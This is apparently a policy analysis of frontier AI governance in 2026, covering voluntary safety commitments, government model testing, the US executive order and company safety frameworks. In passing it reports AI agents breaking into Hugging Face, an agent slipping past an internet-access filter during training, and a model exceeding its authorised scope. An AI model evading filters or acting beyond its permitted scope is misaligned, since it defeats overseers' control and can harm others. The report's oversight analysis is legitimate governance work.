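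Nearly 16 months after the Seoul deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (which had signed as Zhipu) still had not published a framework. Z.ai's chief executive had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Among the five companies that had published frameworks, the institute describes Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own survey response. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing their frameworks.

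The survey also adds to the 2024 evidence on the White House promises. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It gave that answer weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but did not say which companies had shared what. On red-teaming, the experts praised OpenAI's external testing as strong, but OpenAI told the institute that this testing finished only after broad internal use. That order may serve customers well, but it does less to protect anyone from a model that causes trouble before release.

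The institute's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger threshold. For some, the decision now depends partly on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

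It is harder to say whether these companies have broken the Seoul commitments. The rules may allow a company to revise its framework if it explains the change openly. But the promise to stop had no exception for cases where a competitor presses ahead, and a framework that adds one is hard to reconcile with that promise. There is a serious argument for the exception, since a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. But the companies could have made that argument in May 2024, when they signed the commitments without the exception.

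The companies have reasonable grounds for objecting to the index. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are true, and it keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Two of the index's 37 indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the statement on superintelligence. A company could keep every promise to a government and still do badly on both. The institute also warns that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they face binding rules, so a missing framework may be less informative about them. However, companies can use the survey to correct the public record, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it.

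The index allows only a crude test of whether signing at Seoul changed anything, because every non-Chinese company in it signed, leaving no non-signatories outside China to compare them with. All five companies with frameworks had signed, and the two companies that did not sign have none. But those two are Chinese, and the Chinese companies that did sign had not published frameworks either.

New laws make it even harder to isolate the effect. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must supply theirs to the AI Office. A company that published or improved a framework in 2026 may therefore have done so more because of a legal deadline than because of a promise made in Seoul. The Paris deadline plausibly prompted some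 of the twelve companies to write a framework they would otherwise have put off. There is much less evidence that any of them then delayed or changed a model because of the promise.

### Would the 2026 Accord do better?

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and verifiable by the public.

A precise commitment states a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The Accord is only partly precise. Outsiders can check some of its December milestones, but it does not specify what evidence would show that a company's controls work as intended.

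On the second recommendation, the researchers object to asking companies in different businesses to make identical promises. The 2023 commitments asked companies that developed few models to protect model weights. As a better example, the researchers cite 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different kinds of platform. The Accord has a narrower group of signatories than the 2023 commitments, but it still asks the same four things of Anthropic and of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The four layers have some relevance to Nvidia, which also develops models and has published a Seoul framework, but they leave out its role as a supplier to the other five companies.

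The Accord does worst on public verification. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing to explain what they did about each commitment, especially what they would not have done otherwise. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but nobody has promised one. A researcher who repeated the 2024 exercise in February 2027 could give a company points for naming its auditor and announcing its process for internal controls. Anything reported only to the board would score zero. As a result, a company whose auditor found a serious fault and made it fix the problem could score the same as one whose auditor checked very little.

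## How do government institutes test models with the companies that make them?

The UK's AISI and a counterpart in the US Commerce Department test frontier models under agreements with developers, often before public release. These agreements are voluntary, like the promises to the White House, but they give officials access to the model itself, which a published framework or a report to a company's board does not.

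The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its main work, testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, changed little with the first renaming.

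### How a testing agreement works

The two sides first sign a general agreement. The American institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta, which signed all three sets of promises to governments, was not among the five companies.

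The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. Officials can examine models before release and keep studying them afterwards. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, as they do with AISI. CAISI can run tests in classified settings, which presumably lets it use secret information that officials would not put on a company's servers. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

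NIST's announcement did not explain who owns the test results, whether the developer sees them first or whether the developer can block their publication. Nor did it mention any power to delay a release. It referred to "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that if testers find something alarming, they tell the developer and the developer decides what to do. Other parts of the government at least learn about upcoming models.

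### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the company called the model "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity and limited it to approved organisations. Most outsiders therefore could not check the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* checked it with two kinds of test.

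The simpler tests were capture-the-flag exercises. On expert-level tasks, AISI averaged each model's results over five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

Real attacks involve many steps across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial scouting to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same network, so its comparison is more useful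 than comparing the companies' own test results.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing could probably get better results.

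These findings were soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Some of the rise on The Last Ones may be luck, since ten attempts is a small number, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI's forecasts were also soon out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially beat that trend. AISI would have missed the change between April and May under an agreement that allowed only one test before release.

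Anthropic had already held Mythos Preview back from the public, so AISI's work did not decide whether it was released. AISI provided a second opinion from a body that does not sell the model, and advised everyone else to install security updates, control who has access and keep good logs.

### The American institute's troubles

CAISI has had a harder time. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that it lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, though the new agreements might bring it more resources. No law gives the institute permanent standing. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes his removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. Chris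 Fall replaced him.

Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* adds that Fall's tenure lasted only a few months and that the head of NIST is now acting director. It also claims that the institute gets $10 million a year, far less than AISI gets, that it has published no safety assessments since August, and that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Head Topics does not name the outlet behind the story, so these claims need confirmation.

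The institute still publishes guidance. In October, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their controls during training or testing. These include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November, the institute sought comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Such guidance can improve everyone's testing, but the public also needs to know what the institute found in its own tests.

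### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a second route for government testing. Mythos Preview's hacking skills had helped prompt it. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
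2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Terms on confidentiality and intellectual property protect the developer.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to help organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools.

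The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum interval between that release and a public one. The designation depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be designated, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation, and media reports say David Sacks, his former AI adviser, played a large part in the decision. The order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had lost a third of its staff. It gave only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, home of the institute that had done the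 40 evaluations. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside body can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Without published criteria, officials could favour friends and punish enemies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of this in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

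Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but the White House refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September a coalition from left and right was calling for the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the framework while most open-source developers had not, which gives the large companies a head start in preparing for it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still secret, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

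There may be good reasons to keep the hacking test itself secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who takes part or how a company can contest the result.

### Is the American system still voluntary?

The order rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days after Trump signed it, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to tell Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned of a way to get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The government acted before the framework it had just announced existed.

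OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues from these two cases that developers now need permission, whatever the order calls it. The centre leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

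Others stress how little the order requires. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the order as timid. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in statute.

These positions can be reconciled. The order is weak, but the government has other powers, and every developer saw it use one of them on Anthropic. OpenAI could probably have launched GPT-5.6 on schedule without breaking the order, but it had good reason not to try. "Licensing" may be too generous a word, because a company applying for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose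 such restrictions, with disclosure and review by the courts.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Developers also had an earlier reason to fear the administration. According to the Brennan Center, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 (Tom's Hardware dates the label to March). Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that the government would phase out the company's tools over six months. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but the litigation was unresolved in early June.

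The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armed forces use what they buy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. But the department could have acted on that argument by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The label went further by threatening Anthropic's sales to other companies. It seems designed to discourage suppliers from setting any limits.

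Government agencies acted differently from one another as customers. Insurance Journal reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic.

### What the national institutes share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science coordinates this kind of testing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. China is not a member. The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

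The members mainly share methods. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups present, they showed one another testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. They also completed their first joint guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Sharing methods helps institutes with small staffs, and results from different countries are easier to compare if institutes test in similar ways.

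Some early supporters hoped for more. *Safer together*, a 2024 essay from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, suggested joint tests, staff exchanges and rapid alerts about accidents. It also proposed mutual recognition, under which members would accept one another's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to put the same model through ten sets of tests. But if one institute did careless work, the others would inherit its mistakes, and the essay warns that a country relying on a partner's tests could be left without any if relations soured. Mutual recognition also would not give other members access to the model, because a developer's agreement with AISI does not oblige the developer to let Kenya's institute run its own tests.

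### Access by consent

The main weakness of all these arrangements is that a developer can stop cooperating. It can refuse to submit its next model. It can also allow fewer days of testing, leave more safeguards on or answer fewer questions, and outsiders would probably never know. Even if no developer does any of this, the possibility may affect an institute's work, because testers who will need access to next year's model have a reason to be lenient with this year's. Private evaluators such as METR face the same pressure. *Safer together* therefore advises institutes to value companies' expertise and access while guarding against capture.

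The argument for voluntary testing is that it gave officials access to models when no law would have. The American institute has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. More than two years later, according to Crowell & Moring, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. If the institute had waited for a law, it would not have done any of its 40 early evaluations. Voluntary agreements can also cover models that a company never releases, which a law limited to products on sale would not.

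Voluntary testing agreements have also survived some bad relations between companies and governments. Anthropic kept its renegotiated agreement with CAISI while it was in court with another part of the US government. It had good reason to, because it needed allies in Washington, and a company with less to lose might have withdrawn.

On balance, the defence of voluntary testing is convincing for finding out what models can do, but much less so for stopping a dangerous one. AISI learned a lot about Mythos Preview with Anthropic's permission, but when the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June, it used a legal power. The defence also weakens with time. Relying on consent made sense in 2024 because there was no law, but the success of those agreements does not justify continuing without one.

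A developer's consent may not be enough. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists as an open question whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models even if their developers are willing to share them. Every model in AISI's published comparison with Mythos Preview came from an American company.

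## How far can a company govern itself?

A developer's safety framework is supposed to establish in advance how the developer will respond to alarming test results, whether from AISI or its own staff. How much the framework binds the developer depends on which capability triggers a rule, how the developer tests for it, which safeguards the rule then requires, who judges whether those safeguards are good enough, and who can change the rule.

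### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets several capability thresholds, including one for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons with catastrophic effect. For such models, Anthropic must maintain safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

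The test for whether a model has reached a threshold is less definite than the threshold itself. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. The company's most accurate tests change too often to write into a policy, so since October 2024 it has instead required its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. This gives them more room to reach a convenient conclusion than a test score would.

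Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, after deciding. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. No public authority has a vote on any of this. As internal checks, at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

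The policy has led to stronger safeguards at least once. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not fully done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise. Anthropic (2026) records that the same revision extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, after the company had once finished its evaluations three days late. Both changes have sensible explanations, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

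A threshold for automated research may soon matter more than the one for weapons. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. For example, if effective computing power (raw computing multiplied by gains in efficiency) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

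In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It says the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, which has proved hard to define. Four months later, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though METR's measure may differ slightly from the policy's. Still, Anthropic was adjusting the definition when its models may have been approaching the threshold, and it alone judges whether they have crossed it.

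### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for hacking ability, above High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. In this case the framework worked roughly as intended, since a result from the company's own tests slowed work on a valuable product.

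OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing, and that it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied its new measures were simply a reaction to it. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

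A second pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. AP instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

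Shelving a planned product is expensive, and no court or regulator is known to have ordered it. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can restrain itself, but weaker evidence that a framework will make it do so in time. OpenAI both wrote the requirements for the August restart and judged that it had met them. Less than four weeks later, another agent got around its controls.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

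According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic removed that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause was a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for all. A developer that paused alone, Anthropic argued, would let those with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. However, Anthropic concedes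 in the July version of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the problem.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It has also made three promises that depend on its rivals:

- If it clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
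- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.
- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research, so the two promises to delay do not apply until Anthropic judges that it has such a model or soon will. None of the three promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also where the old pledge would have mattered most. However, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals would create the risk anyway, the new policy requires it to publish its reasoning and get approval from both the board and the Trust.

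*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. That criticism seems fair, because a rival considering a joint pause now has to consider that Anthropic might revise its commitments.

Anthropic can still choose to stop. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. The company's next model would begin pretraining, the first large stage of development, in January instead of November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional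 employees to safety and security work. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he also said that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Outsiders have little way to check this timetable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less newsworthy. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, so customers noticed little. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds were due to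 buy the stock that day, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the delay.

### Staged access

A company that doesn't want to release a dangerous model to everyone can release it to selected users first. In this approach, called staged access, the developer decides who may use a capability and with which safeguards. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic described judging applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, then relaxing some safeguards for those who passed. For example, a security firm might be allowed to ask about software flaws that the public version refuses to discuss.

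Staged access gives defenders a head start and lets the company withdraw a capability from anyone who misuses it, but it can also cost the company sales. Tech Trenches relays a post in which Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has since paused the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve.

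The company alone decides whose systems get the early protection. A small hospital that it turns down has no regulator to appeal to, and the company may trust large customers more than it trusts small ones or its competitors. The government's role in choosing partners under the June 2026 order does not solve these problems, since officials can have favourites too.

Staged access also does little to restrict the developer, whose own staff are usually the first to use a model. Anthropic recommends that once a model can automate research, developers should prevent even the chief executive from getting around the rules on its use. But it will not promise to follow this recommendation unconditionally. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors'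 capabilities. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

### The Trust and the Foundation

Both companies have an internal body that is supposed to put the mission before profit. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and could choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. In 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

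The Trust's powers over safety decisions are narrower. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for any report that justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to rivals. The policy gives the Trust no general veto over releases, and the board only has to consult it when changing the rules. If the trustees object, their main remedy is to choose different directors later, which may be too late to affect the model in dispute.

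A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release. These are stronger formal powers than the Trust has under Anthropic's policy. However, at the time of the restructuring, largely the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been checking their own decisions.

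The non-profit's best-known use of its control came in November 2023, before the restructuring, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but could not keep the company together afterwards. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

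### A two-company pause

Even directors who care about safety may hesitate to stop if they expect a rival to continue. Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause for safety work. The illustrative payoffs below show how good each outcome is for the companies, with A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

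If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing together. Exchanging promises doesn't help if there is no penalty for breaking them.

Now suppose that the companies agree to pause, that inspectors catch half of all violations, and that a violator who is caught loses 3. The average penalty for continuing is then 1.5, which lowers the payoff from continuing to 2.5 if the rival pauses and −0.5 if the rival continues. Pausing still gives 3 if the rival pauses and 0 if it continues, so both companies prefer to pause. Without a penalty, continuing would gain a company 1 in this example whatever its rival does, so the agreement holds when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater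 than 1. A penalty of 3 needs a detection rate above one in three, and no penalty is large enough if nobody can detect violations.

Verification can be enough by itself if the companies are more afraid of an accident. Suppose this fear lowers the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2. Each company now prefers to pause if the other pauses (3 against 2), but still prefers to continue if the other continues (1 against 0). A will pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause, and inspectors can give A that confidence without fining anybody.

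The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, both players want to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it starts to consider a catastrophe more harmful, not when it gets fewer chips. The article also explains why inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions.

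The table treats a pause as all or nothing. A delay of two or six weeks probably hurts a company much less than the drop from 1 to 0 would, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to delay alone. The table also counts only the companies' interests. The public would bear much of the damage from an accident, so two companies could rationally continue when everyone else would be better off if they stopped.

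### What developers say about acting alone

People inside the industry have made much the same argument. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published by AI company employees in July 2026, argued that restraint by individual companies would not be enough. In September, Amodei linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he argued, models were worth studying closely and were also helping to build their successors faster. After the Hugging Face attack, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

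Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, the one step it could take alone. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

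Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he also made his best case for what a company can achieve without it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often become more interested in the practice as a result. He calls this a race to the top. It works better for a company in the lead, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this trade-off is a poor one if even the best practices on offer are inadequate. The post also quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

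A company's own restraint can fall well short of what its leader thinks companies should adopt. Amodei thinks that companies should perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic, which he leads, is waiting only 14. He may lengthen the wait, and even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. But a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that did not.

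In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to leaving the remedy to the competitors. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, even if Amodei is right.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies do sometimes hold back a model without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic also did in 2026. But Meta's delay did not limit how fast its competitors could train their own models.

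## Could the industry run its own regulator?

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so developers have a reason to want one body that holds them all to the same rules. Their existing joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, is not a regulator, but in 2026 three of its founding companies began planning a body that would be closer to one.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

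Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a non-profit that its members fund and direct. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to write a safety framework, supports outside safety research, and gives members a channel to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The channel is probably the most useful of these, because a developer that finds a new way around its own safeguards can warn the others without telling attackers.

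The Forum cannot force companies to do anything. Developers can refuse to join, and members can leave. The Forum has no right to inspect members' laboratories, no power to fine members and no say in whether they release a model. It can help companies that are already careful to improve, but it can only try to persuade the others.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 14 July that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an American-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He wanted to base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. He expected industry to provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

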